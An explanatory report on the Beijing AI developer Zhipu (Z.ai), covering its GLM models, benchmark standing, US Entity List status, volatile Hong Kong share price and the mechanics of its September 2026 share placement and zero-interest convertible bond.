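# Zhipu's $5 billion financing of September 2026 and Tang Jie's view of AI safety

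## Zhipu before September 2026

Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code. It operates as Z.ai outside China, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. On 13 September 2026 it announced about $5 billion in financing, about $2 billion from selling new shares and the rest from a bond that lenders can exchange for shares, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). According to press reports that month, its founder, Tang Jie, considers safety a lower-order concern until developers reach artificial general intelligence.

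### Founders and aim

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, both computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu in 2019. It grew out of the university's Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory that worked on organising facts so that machines could search them and draw inferences from them. *Zhipu* means roughly "atlas of knowledge", and the company went public as Knowledge Atlas Technology. It began using the brand Z.ai abroad in 2025. Its English legal name later changed to Z.AI Co., Ltd., which appears on a share return of 4 December 2026, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026).

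Tang, a Tsinghua professor, had experience with very large models before most competitors did. In 2021 Tang led the training of WuDao 2.0, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. This account comes from KrASIA's history of Zhipu, which draws on interviews by the Chinese business publication 36Kr. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, once compared the company to a male engineering student at Tsinghua, very capable but short on "emotional value".

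Tang is a founder of Zhipu, but he was not among the directors listed in an exchange announcement by Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026), dated 7 July. The announcement lists Liu Debing as chairman, Zhang as an executive director and Li as a non-executive one. Tang's statements about safety therefore have a founder's influence inside the company, but they are not statements by its board.

The company's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, reported in July that Zhipu was putting that aim ahead of quick profits. Definitions of AGI vary widely. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that can act on their own and do most paid jobs better than people. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade systems on how well they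 perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, so that AGI arrives by levels and has no single date. Others reserve the term for a system that learns unfamiliar skills as readily as a person does. AGI may already exist under the loosest definitions but could be years off under the strictest, and no body has the authority to choose between them.

### Models and customers

Zhipu's models are called GLM, for General Language Model, and the company publishes the weights, or parameters, of its flagship versions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an open-weight release as one in which the developer makes the core parameters public, so that anyone can download the model, run it and build on it. Users can also retrain the model, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. Closed models such as Anthropic's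 Claude stay on servers the developer controls, and customers reach them through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another.

Releasing a model's weights does not by itself make the model open source, because the standard definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. Zhipu's terms are still generous. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and added no regional restrictions.

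Zhipu can still earn money from a model whose weights it gives away. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most users pay Zhipu or a cloud company to run it for them. By July 2026 Alibaba's cloud division was recommending GLM-5.2 directly to its customers, one of the division's salespeople told 36Kr.

For most of its history, Zhipu earned its money by installing models for government bodies and large companies and adapting each one to the customer, which took a great deal of labour. One employee described attending meetings on a customer's behalf, preparing the customer's slides and picking up the customer's children to get a project signed off sooner. Consumers were a small part of its business. Zhipu's chatbot had 10.43 million monthly users in March 2025, against 97.36 million for Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance.

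Early in 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek disrupted this business with R1, an open-weight model that KrASIA describes as comparable to OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the price. One Zhipu employee estimated that nearly 30% of the company's customers switched to DeepSeek, and Zhipu offered steep discounts to keep some of the others. At an emergency meeting in May 2025, its core executives and a few shareholders decided to stop building separate models for text, images and code and to build one large model instead. They planned to train it on a combination of reasoning data, coding data and "agentic" data, which teaches a model to use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Quite a few shareholders objected to the cost.

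The result was GLM-4.5, which Zhipu released in July 2025, three months late. Programmers began using it as a cheap substitute for Claude because it came close to Claude Sonnet 4 on some coding tests at about a seventh of the price. This was partly luck. According to one employee, the company began training without strongly prioritizing any of the three abilities, but customers kept asking for help with software development. In September 2025 Zhipu started selling the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, and it has since promoted sales through its API as well. Around 100 of its researchers now work on text and coding, and about ten train models that handle images and other media.

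Zhipu had to hire people for every batch of new installation contracts. Serving another customer over the internet takes more computing power but hardly any more staff.

### GLM against the best US models

GLM-5.2 made Zhipu's reputation abroad. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from a set of evaluations (*GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). GLM-5.1, a model of the same size, had scored 11 points lower, and the next open-weight models were 7 points behind. KrASIA lists three models that ranked above GLM-5.2 at the time, all American and closed: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Claude Opus 4.8 did better on three benchmarks of hours-long coding jobs, according to *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, a newsletter issue from the education company DeepLearning.AI.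 GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*.

GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August, built on the same base model as GLM-5.2. The improvement came mainly from more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on chosen kinds of task. TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* names coding, long agentic tasks and cybersecurity as the targets. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives the model a score of 60 on a slightly revised version of the index, eighth among 181 models in its price class. GLM-5.3 was tied at the top of the open-weight table with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI, also of Beijing, had released in July.

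On 1 September, by Mozilla's count, closed models held the first four places on the index and open models the next four, with the best open model three points behind the leader. Mozilla counted as open some models whose developers had promised to publish the weights but had not yet done so. Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, with the weights to come later. Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on a cybersecurity index run by the research group Epoch AI, but that closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier.

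On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index that gives 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. GLM-5.3 scored 32, compared with 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker Anthropic model. Part of GLM-5.3's gap to the leader came from newer American models and part from the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model from the open-weight developers, was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 points behind on the new one.

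That difference should lower confidence in the summer's near-parity. Developers can tune a model to public tests, intentionally or not, and private tests remove that advantage. But harder tests also spread scores out, so the 26-point gap doesn't translate into a specific number of months.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap in time, using a separate scale designed for comparisons over the years. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, at a level that a publicly available American model had reached 93 days earlier. Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.4, is hard to compare with it. The company opened GLM-5.4 to Coding Plan subscribers on 23 November without benchmark results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Zhipu said that it would open the API after a safety assessment and that it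 planned to publish the weights; a considerably larger model would follow soon, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The API opened on 2 December at the same price as the previous model's. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) describes GLM-5.4 as performing at the level of models with two to three trillion parameters, which is a rough measure. Judging by GLM-5.3, Zhipu in December 2026 is one of the leading Chinese developers, behind Moonshot, and probably further from the American ones than it seemed in August.

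### The Entity List

Zhipu is also subject to US export restrictions. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce added it and several subsidiaries to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the US government regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy. The department said that Zhipu's research in advanced AI helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no basis in fact.

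Under the listing, anyone who wants to send Zhipu an item covered by US export rules needs a licence first, and the department refuses by default. The rules cover American goods, software and technical data wherever they are, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Chips matter most to an AI developer, and Zhipu cannot simply order Nvidia's AI processors or servers built around them.

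Since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to every buyer in China, so the listing matters most when those general limits loosen. Semafor noted in August 2026 that the Trump administration was easing restrictions on some chips, but a supplier still needs a specific licence to sell such chips to a company on the list.

The listing does not prevent American customers from using GLM. In October 2026, Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, under what Yicai reported was a usage-based revenue-sharing arrangement. The listing also does not by itself bar foreign investors from owning Zhipu's shares.

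### The share price

Those shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Zhipu sold 37.4 million of them at HK$116.20 each, raising over HK$4.3 billion (about $560 million) at a valuation of about HK$51 billion, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the sponsor and underwriters. Investors were unenthusiastic at first. MiniMax, a rival with a larger consumer business, listed a day later and was worth nearly twice as much as Zhipu after its first day of trading.

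GLM-5.2 reversed that. The shares rose about 32% on the first trading day after its release. They reached a record of HK$2,980 on 26 June, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). The price had risen more than twenty-fivefold in under six months, and the company was worth HK$1.3 trillion at its peak.

The shares fell faster than they had risen, losing 28.49% on Friday 17 July and another 19.56% on Monday 20 July, when they closed at HK$890.50. Over the two sessions the price fell by more than two-fifths, and Zhipu lost over HK$300 billion of market value. According to the newsletter China AI Dispatch, the main cause was Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released with open weights early that Friday. It displaced GLM at the top of a ranking for web-interface code. A forecast of steadily growing subscriptions looks less secure if customers can download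 a better model and switch to it over a weekend. Zhipu had also been one of very few ways to invest in Chinese AI models on a stock exchange, and Moonshot was now preparing its own listing.

The newsletter mentions two further causes, profit-taking and the end of the first lock-up on 8 July, which freed some early holders to sell. Zhipu had also increased the supply of shares by placing new ones, which The Standard (2026) reported the same day. A two-day fall can't be divided precisely among these causes, but the timing makes Kimi K3 the more likely trigger, since the lock-up had ended more than a week before.

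The shares then partly recovered, surging in late August after Zhipu said it was behind Ox Alpha, a high-scoring model that had appeared without a developer's name. By midday on 1 September they stood at HK$1,230, after the company reported a smaller first-half loss, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). By Friday 11 September, the last trading day before Zhipu announced the new financing, they had fallen to HK$793, which was still nearly seven times the January offer price but 73% below the June record.

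## How the $5 billion was raised: new shares and a convertible bond

Zhipu sold 21,965,000 new shares for HK$15.68 billion and borrowed RMB 20.14 billion through a one-year convertible bond. The total was about HK$39.3 billion, according to the business publication Caixin (*智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资*, 2026).

Zhipu signed the placement agreement on Saturday 12 September and announced the deal the next day, according to 东方财富网's *智谱拟配售净筹156.64亿港元 同时发行201.4亿元零息可转债* (2026). Some reports that Sunday evening already called the financing complete, including 证券时报's *智谱，约50亿美元融资落定* (2026) and 吕's short notice *智谱以零息+溢价转股形式融资50亿美元* (2026). At that point Zhipu had signed both contracts but had received no money and still had to meet conditions in each. The share sale closed on 16 September and the bond on 18 September, according to the company's completion filing, as summarised in TMTPost's (钛媒体) *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券*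 (2026).

### The share placement

In a placement, a company sells new shares at a fixed price to a few chosen investors rather than to the public. Zhipu sold H shares, which are shares of mainland Chinese companies that trade in Hong Kong. The price was HK$714 a share, 9.96% below Friday's close of HK$793. Zhipu received HK$15.66 billion after costs.

A Hong Kong company that issues shares for cash must normally offer them first to existing shareholders, in proportion to their holdings, or hold a shareholder vote. Under a general mandate, shareholders instead give the directors permission in advance, usually once a year, to issue new shares up to 20% of the existing number. The directors can then sell shares over a weekend, before the news moves the price. Zhipu used a general mandate for the placement. For the bond, its share return for November, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月*, lists shareholder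 approval on 22 June 2026, four days before the share price reached its record of HK$2,980. Those shareholders probably did not expect the company to sell new shares at HK$714.

The exchange also limits the price. A company using a general mandate may not sell shares for cash at a discount of 20% or more to a benchmark, which is the higher of the latest closing price and the average of the last five. Zhipu's shares had dropped sharply that week, so the average was higher, at HK$891.90. 东方财富网 put the discount at 19.95%. A 20% discount would have meant a price of HK$713.52, so HK$714 was the lowest whole-dollar price the rule allowed.

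Zhipu set the lowest price it could without calling a shareholders' meeting, probably deliberately. Buyers may have wanted a still lower price. Headlines usually put the discount at about 10%, which makes it look ordinary.

Companies offer a discount because buyers commit, usually within hours, to a large block of shares at a fixed price, and the market price may fall before they can sell any of them. Zhipu's block was large even for a heavily traded share. On 13 November, about HK$3.2 billion of its shares had traded by early afternoon, according to 东方财富网's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026). The placement was almost five times that amount, although the share price was much higher in September. Buying or selling that many shares on the open market would have moved the price a lot.

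Measured against Friday's close, the discount cost Zhipu HK$1.74 billion. Its fees and other expenses for the placement came to less than HK$19 million.

Zhipu has not named the buyers. The completion filing describes them as at least six investors, all independent of the company, none of whom became a substantial shareholder, which in Hong Kong means holding 10% or more. The exchange's rules require a company to name the buyers only if there are fewer than six. In its earlier placement in July, Zhipu offered shares inside the United States only to "qualified institutional buyers", which are large professional investors such as funds and insurers, and sold the rest offshore, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *PLACING OF NEW H SHARES UNDER GENERAL MANDATE*. American institutions could therefore buy shares in a company on the Entity List, at least in July.

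### The convertible bond

The bond pays no interest. Investors paid 100.5% of its face value and will get back 100% when it falls due on 16 September 2027, unless they have exchanged it for shares by then. The conversion price is HK$892.50, which is 25% above the placement price and 12.55% above Friday's close. Zhipu received $3.016 billion before costs and $3.011 billion after.

The amount of bond that converts into one share has a face value of HK$892.50, and the investor paid 0.5% more than that, or HK$896.96. If the share price is HK$700 when the bond falls due, the investor takes the HK$892.50 in cash rather than a share worth less, and loses HK$4.46, or 0.5%. If the share price is HK$1,000, the investor converts and makes HK$103, or 11.5%. The table compares these results with those of an investor who bought a share in the placement at HK$714 and held it for the same time. It leaves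 out changes in exchange rates and assumes that Zhipu can repay.

| Share price in September 2027 | Bondholder's choice | Bondholder's result | Placement buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HK$330 | Takes cash | −0.5% | −53.8% |
| HK$700 | Takes cash | −0.5% | −2.0% |
| HK$892.50 | Either | −0.5% | +25.0% |
| HK$1,000 | Converts | +11.5% | +40.1% |
| HK$1,500 | Converts | +67.2% | +110.1% |

The bondholder does better than the placement buyer only if the share price ends below about HK$710. In return for that protection, the bondholder gives up the first 25% rise in the share price above the placement price.

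### Why investors accepted a negative yield

A lender who pays 100.5 and gets back 100 a year later loses about 0.5%. Investors accepted this because the bond came with an option, the right to acquire shares at HK$892.50 however high the market price goes. An option is worth more when the share price swings widely, because its holder gains from a large rise and loses nothing extra from a large fall. Few large companies have had a share price as unstable as Zhipu's.

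The Black–Scholes formula, the standard method of valuing options, gives a rough estimate of that right's value. Its main inputs are the share price, the conversion price, the time left and the volatility, which measures how much the share price moves in a year. With a share price of HK$714 and a volatility of 50%, and ignoring interest rates, the estimate is about HK$85 per share, or 9% of the bond's face value. With a volatility of 80%, it is about HK$170, or 19%. Even 80% is a cautious assumption, because the shares had lost more than two-fifths of their value in two trading days in July.

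On those figures, Zhipu gave its lenders an option worth between $280 million and $570 million, and they paid $15 million above face value. The option's true value was probably lower, because hedging such a volatile share is expensive and because the option is worthless if Zhipu fails. Zhipu paid for the loan with this claim on its future share price instead of interest, and existing shareholders bear the cost if the price rises far enough. 证券时报 called the combination of zero interest and an issue price above face value an important signal. The terms partly reflect confidence in Zhipu, but a very volatile share would produce similar terms even if investors had no strong view on where the price was heading.

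Many buyers of convertible bonds have no such view. They are funds that buy the bond, borrow some of the company's shares and sell them, a practice known as hedging. Suppose a fund holds the bond equivalent of one Zhipu share and sells half a borrowed share at HK$714. If the share price falls to HK$330, the fund loses HK$4 on the bond and makes HK$192 on the borrowed half-share. If the price rises to HK$1,500, the fund makes HK$603 on the bond and loses HK$393 on the half-share. Before the cost of borrowing the shares, it makes money in both cases and loses only if the price ends between roughly HK$705 and HK$1,080. In practice funds adjust the hedge as the price moves, but they are still betting on a large move in either direction.

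In May, the aluminium producer China Hongqiao issued a similar bond and bought back some of its own shares at the same time. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that worked on the bond, said the buyback was expected to make it easier for bond investors to set up their hedges, improve the bond's terms and limit the fall in the share price. Zhipu instead sold more shares alongside its bond.

Currency also explains part of the negative yield. The debt is denominated in yuan, although all payments are in dollars. Interest rates are lower in yuan than in dollars, so a lender who accepts no interest for a year gives up less in yuan. Suppose one-year rates are 1.5% in yuan and 4% in dollars. A dollar investor could then agree today to sell yuan in a year at about 2.5% above the current exchange rate. That would turn the bond's return of minus 0.5% in yuan into about plus 2% in dollars, and the investor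 would also hold the option to convert the bond into shares.

Convertible bonds with negative yields are unusual in Hong Kong. Linklaters (2025) reported that one issued by a state-owned Chinese financial institution in September 2025 was the first in Hong Kong dollars in nearly 20 years.

A closer comparison is Shenzhen Xunce Technology, a data-analytics company that listed in Hong Kong in December 2025. It too sold new shares and a one-year, zero-interest bond in yuan at the same time, as Davis Polk's *Xunce concurrent HK$784M placement of new H shares and CNY1.36B convertible bonds* describes. According to Webull's *Shenzhen Xunce prices RMB 1.36 billion US dollar-settled zero-coupon convertible bonds* (2026), Xunce issued the bond at 100% of face value in July 2026 and must repay 101.75%. The conversion price was HK$123.86, about 15% above the price of the new shares. Two months later,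 Zhipu borrowed almost fifteen times as much, with a yield and a conversion price that were both more favourable to the company. This suggests strong demand for Zhipu's bond, or at least for the option to convert it into shares.

### The one-year term and the dollar payments

Zhipu's bond and Xunce's both run for 363 days, probably because of a Chinese rule that companies must register foreign borrowing lasting longer than a year with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. A shorter bond needs no registration, so a company can issue it within days of deciding to.

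The short term has drawbacks for both sides. The option to convert is worth less with one year to run than with five, the term of many convertible bonds, and the share price has less time to recover from a fall. The larger drawback for Zhipu is that it may have to raise the whole sum again within a year. A five-year bond would have given it more time to turn its spending on models into revenue before the debt fell due.

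The currency terms leave Zhipu with some of the exchange-rate risk. The debt is fixed in yuan and equals $3.0 billion at the rate implied by the sale, about 6.71 yuan to the dollar. Zhipu would need $3.1 billion to repay it if the yuan strengthened to 6.50, or $2.88 billion if it weakened to 7.00. Zhipu keeps its accounts in yuan, so the debt stays the same size on its books. The company bears the risk only to the extent that it keeps the proceeds, or earns its income, in dollars.

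The bond's terms convert yuan into Hong Kong dollars at a fixed rate of about HK$1.17 per yuan, so changes in the exchange rate do not affect the number of shares that bondholders can claim.

The bonds trade on the Vienna MTF, a market run by the Vienna Stock Exchange. Issuers often list bonds there because the process is quick and some funds are allowed to hold only listed securities. Any shares from conversion will trade in Hong Kong.

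### Dilution

Dilution is the fall in existing shareholders' percentage of a company when it issues new shares. Zhipu had about 465.6 million shares before the deal, counting both H shares and unlisted shares, and about 487.6 million after the placement. If all the bondholders convert, they will receive another 26,365,026 shares, according to the November return, which would bring the total to about 514.0 million.

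Reports give different percentages for those conversion shares because they divide by different totals. Caixin's 5.66% is based on the number of shares before the deal. The figure of about 5.4% in Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026) matches the total after the placement. The conversion shares come to 5.13% of the total after conversion. The placement shares equal 4.72% of the total before the deal and 4.50% of the total after the placement.

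If the bond were fully converted, the deal would create 48.3 million shares, or 9.4% of the enlarged company. An investor who owned 10% of Zhipu before September would then own 9.06%.

The deal affects the market more than it affects ownership, because only H shares trade in Hong Kong. About 241 million H shares existed before the deal. The placement increased that number by 9%, and full conversion of the bond would bring the increase to 20%.

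Zhipu could have avoided the debt by selling only shares. At HK$714 it would have had to sell about 33 million more, leaving new investors with 10.6% of the company. If the share price rises enough for bondholders to convert, the bond will therefore have reduced the dilution by little more than one percentage point. But it is doubtful that Zhipu could have sold 55 million shares at that price in one weekend, since it had already priced 22 million at the lowest level the rules allowed.

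### The market's reaction

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the announcement, Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 10.5% and closed at HK$721, down 9.1%. Yicai Global explained that new shares dilute existing holders and often set off a short-term sell-off.

Dilution explains very little of the drop, because Zhipu received cash for the new shares. If investors had valued the old business at Friday's price and added the cash from the placement, each share would have been worth about HK$789, only 0.5% less than before. Instead, the existing shares lost HK$33.5 billion in value, more than twice what the placement raised.

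The placement price is a better explanation. Large investors had just agreed to buy at HK$714, and few others had reason to pay much more for the same share. Anyone who had secured shares at that price could also profit quickly by selling above it. The bond's buyers may have added to the selling by hedging. Some investors probably saw the deal as bad news, since it was Zhipu's second large fundraising in about two months and came after a steep fall in the share price.

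The shares then partly recovered, rising 5.9% on 16 September and another 2.8% on 17 September, to HK$740, after management raised its revenue forecast, Yicai Global reported. Given those gains, they must have closed at about HK$680 on 15 September, so the placement's buyers, who had to pay HK$714 the next day, could have bought more cheaply on the exchange. By 17 September the buyers were ahead by 3.6%, but the share price was still 7% lower than before the announcement and 17% below the conversion price.

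That recovery did not last. The price had dropped to HK$412.20 by early afternoon on 13 November, and a week later it was down another 10% that day, to HK$323.60, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). On 24 November it rose as much as 15% in the morning, then fell back to HK$329.40, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026). Investors who had bought in the placement and still held their shares had lost 54%, or about HK$8.4 billion in total.

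Large daily swings continued into December. The shares were down more than 10% at one point on 2 December, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股冲高回落 智谱跌超10%* (2026), and up 20% on the morning of 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). Zhipu's rival MiniMax rose 48% that morning, so the cause was probably not specific to Zhipu. Even a 20% rise makes little difference to the bond, because the shares would have to rise 171% from their 24 November price to reach HK$892.50.

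### What Zhipu owes if the shares stay low

No bondholder had converted by the end of November. The whole RMB 20.14 billion was still outstanding, and the conversion price had not changed. A holder who converted when the share price was HK$330 would have given up a claim to HK$892.50 in cash for each share received.

If the price stays below HK$892.50 until September 2027, Zhipu must repay the full amount. That is about 21 times its revenue for the first half of 2026, which was RMB 953.9 million according to the company's *INTERIM RESULTS ANNOUNCEMENT FOR THE SIX MONTHS ENDED JUNE 30, 2026* (2026). Revenue had grown fivefold in a year, so the ratio will probably be lower when the bond falls due. But Zhipu was spending more than twice its revenue on research and development, so it cannot count on repaying the debt from profits.

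Zhipu could repay the bond by keeping enough of the money it has raised, but it raised most of that money to spend it. It could borrow again, probably on worse terms if its shares are still far below September's price. Or it could sell more shares. At HK$329.40, with no discount, it would have to issue about 71 million shares to repay the bond, compared with 26 million if the holders had converted. Including the September placement, an investor who owned 10% of Zhipu before the deal would then own 8.3%, instead of 9.06% after full conversion. The bond dilutes existing shareholders least if the share price rises moderately above HK$892.50, and could dilute them most if the price stays low and Zhipu has to sell shares to repay it.

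Bondholders are protected from a fall in the share price only as long as Zhipu can pay. A collapse in the company's business would both lower the share price and make repayment harder, and bondholders could lose far more than 0.5%. Zhipu does not seem close to that point, since it raised $5 billion in September on top of its July placement. The bond's safety in 2027 will depend mainly on how quickly the company spends that money.

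## Why Zhipu needed the money and what it will buy

Zhipu was spending far more than it earned well before September. It lost RMB 2.07 billion on revenue of RMB 953.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *INTERIM RESULTS ANNOUNCEMENT FOR THE SIX MONTHS ENDED JUNE 30, 2026*. Sales were growing rapidly, but every extra sale required more computing power.

### Revenue and losses in the first half of 2026

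All of the growth came from the open platform and API, the part of the business that sells access to GLM over the internet. Its revenue rose about 28-fold, from RMB 29.1 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB 825.2 million a year later, and its share of total revenue rose from 15.2% to 86.5%. Revenue from installing models on customers' own machines fell by a fifth, to RMB 128.7 million. Zhipu said it had become choosier about those contracts and that some customers had moved to the API.

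The platform also stopped losing money on each sale. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service (mostly computing), rose from −0.4% to 24.6%. The installation business still had a higher margin, at 37.9%, so the company's overall margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4% as the platform came to supply most of its revenue.

Customers pay for GLM by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. By the end of August, the platform was processing more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, and the average API price had roughly doubled. Zhipu also reported that the cost of producing a token had fallen by 80%. Some of the price rise may reflect customers switching to newer, more expensive models. Even so, Zhipu probably has more demand than it can serve, because usage grew so much while prices rose.

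Another of Zhipu's figures supports this. The company reported that the ratio of its platform revenue to its total spending on computing, for both training and serving customers, rose about fourteenfold in a year. Platform revenue rose about twenty-eightfold, so spending on computing must have roughly doubled. Most of the extra revenue therefore came from earning more on each unit of computing power.

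Research and development cost RMB 2.13 billion, more than eight times the gross profit. The net loss still shrank 12.1% from a year earlier because of an accounting change. Before the listing, early investors could make Zhipu buy back their shares, and the company recorded the rising value of that right as a loss. This loss was RMB 429 million in the first half of 2025 but only RMB 22 million in 2026, because the right ended when the shares began trading. Excluding this loss, as well as share-based pay and listing costs, the net loss grew 12.1% to RMB 1.96 billion.

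Zhipu had RMB 3.99 billion in cash on 30 June, but it owed nearly as much to banks and computing suppliers. Its bank loans were RMB 2.22 billion, more than three times as much as at the end of 2025, and it owed the suppliers RMB 1.43 billion. It had also paid RMB 1.24 billion in advance, mainly for computing services, up from RMB 116 million six months earlier. Zhipu was evidently reserving capacity as fast as it could and could not have continued for long without new money.

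### Annualised recurring revenue

Half-year accounts are a poor measure of a business growing this quickly, so Zhipu and its investors also use annualised recurring revenue (ARR), which is one month's recurring revenue multiplied by twelve. 证券时报 reported that the platform's ARR rose from $1.0 billion in early July to $1.6 billion at the end of August.

An ARR of $1.6 billion means about $133 million a month in late summer. That is slightly more than the platform's revenue for the whole first half, which was $123 million, or about $20 million a month on average. ARR is so much larger because it projects the latest and best month over a full year, while the half-year accounts cover the weaker months before it.

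The July figure is harder to reconcile with the accounts. An ARR of $1.0 billion means $83 million a month. If June had brought in that much, the previous five months would have produced only $40 million in total. Sales may have jumped in the last weeks of June, after the release of GLM-5.2, or Zhipu may have extrapolated from a short and unusually busy period. Subscriptions could explain some of the gap, because companies recognize revenue from long subscriptions gradually. Customers' advance payments doubled in the first half, to RMB 302 million. No accounting standard defines ARR, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

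On 16 September, two days before the bond sale closed, Zhipu's management told investors it expected ARR to reach $3.0 billion at the end of the year, up from its previous forecast of $2.4 billion. According to Yicai Global, management explained that computing power would no longer be a major limit on revenue growth in the short term. It also expected to start recording revenue in October from its revenue-sharing agreements with cloud companies. Since August, Zhipu had taken more than RMB 1 billion in orders for "CoWork", which builds GLM agents into a company's routine work, mainly in cybersecurity. These orders become revenue only as Zhipu delivers the work.

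To meet the forecast, Zhipu would need revenue to grow about 17% a month from August, reaching $250 million in December. Total revenue for 2026 would be only about $1.2 billion, because revenue was lower in the earlier months. At the platform's first-half margin, gross profit for the second half would be about $250 million. Research alone cost $317 million in the first half, so Zhipu would make a loss even if it met the higher forecast. Hong Kong requires companies to publish results twice a year, and Zhipu's next accounts are not due until the end of March 2027.

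### The July placement

By 30 June Zhipu had used more than 93% of the HK$4.9 billion from its listing. On 9 July it agreed to sell 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous day's close, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's announcement. The sale raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4.0 billion), more than six times as much as the listing.

The shares rose more than 20% at one point on the day of the news, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), whereas they fell on the first trading day after the September announcement. The July buyers received their shares on 13 July, four days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, and had lost 44% by the close on 20 July.

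Zhipu planned to spend the money it raised in July by the end of 2027. By 31 August it had spent 34.92%, according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱以零息+溢价转股形式融资50亿美元，主要用于算力基础设施与模型研发* (2026). That is about HK$11 billion (RMB 9.5 billion) in seven weeks, more than four times its research spending for the first half of the year.

Zhipu probably used far less computing than that in seven weeks. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) lists, among the planned uses, repaying loans that Zhipu took out to build a "strategic reserve" of computing resources. Advance payments to suppliers would also count as money used, even if the computing power arrives months later. Still, only about HK$20.4 billion ($2.6 billion) was left, which would have run out around the end of November if Zhipu had kept spending at the same rate.

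### Why Zhipu raised money again in September

Zhipu already had $2.6 billion in hand, so it did not urgently need to raise $5 billion. The company says it needed more computing power and that conditions for obtaining it were good. In its September filing, as quoted by Wallstreetcn, it described the supply and delivery terms for high-quality computing as relatively favourable, and pointed out that capacity takes time to come into service after a contract is signed.

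There is good evidence that Zhipu had been short of computing power. After it released GLM-5 in February, demand nearly exhausted its capacity, and it temporarily stopped selling the Coding Plan, its main product. Zhipu also raised its ARR forecast by $600 million three days after the financing was announced, which is consistent with a shortage, although management had an obvious interest in giving investors good news that week.

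Zhipu's claim about favourable supply is odder, because two weeks earlier it had referred in its interim results to "persistent global supply constraints on compute". Both statements could be true if a supplier had offered Zhipu a block of capacity in an otherwise tight market. Zhipu would then have had good reason to raise the money and sign quickly.

Training costs also help explain the size of the deal. Zhipu has released a major model about every two months since February: GLM-5, then 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. TMTPost compared training a base model to a single explosion and post-training to an engine that has to keep running, because each new version needs new tasks, many experiments and more testing. About RMB 15 billion of the money Zhipu raised in July was for research and computing, enough for three and a half years of research at the rate it spent in the first half of the year. Since it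 raised more in September, it must have been planning to spend several times faster than before.

Zhipu signed the new placement agreement on Saturday 12 September because a restriction on issuing shares had ended the day before. In July, the company had promised its bank not to issue more shares, or announce a plan to do so, until 60 days after that month's placement closed, unless the bank agreed. A deal of this size takes time to prepare, so Zhipu had probably decided on it before the restriction ended.

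September was a poor time for Zhipu to sell shares, though it had said in July that it wanted to use "favourable market windows". It sold 11% more shares than in July but raised half as much money. It could have waited for the price to recover, or for its planned listing in Shanghai, through which it hoped to raise another RMB 15 billion. Management may have feared that the price would fall further, and it did fall, to less than half the September placement price by late November.

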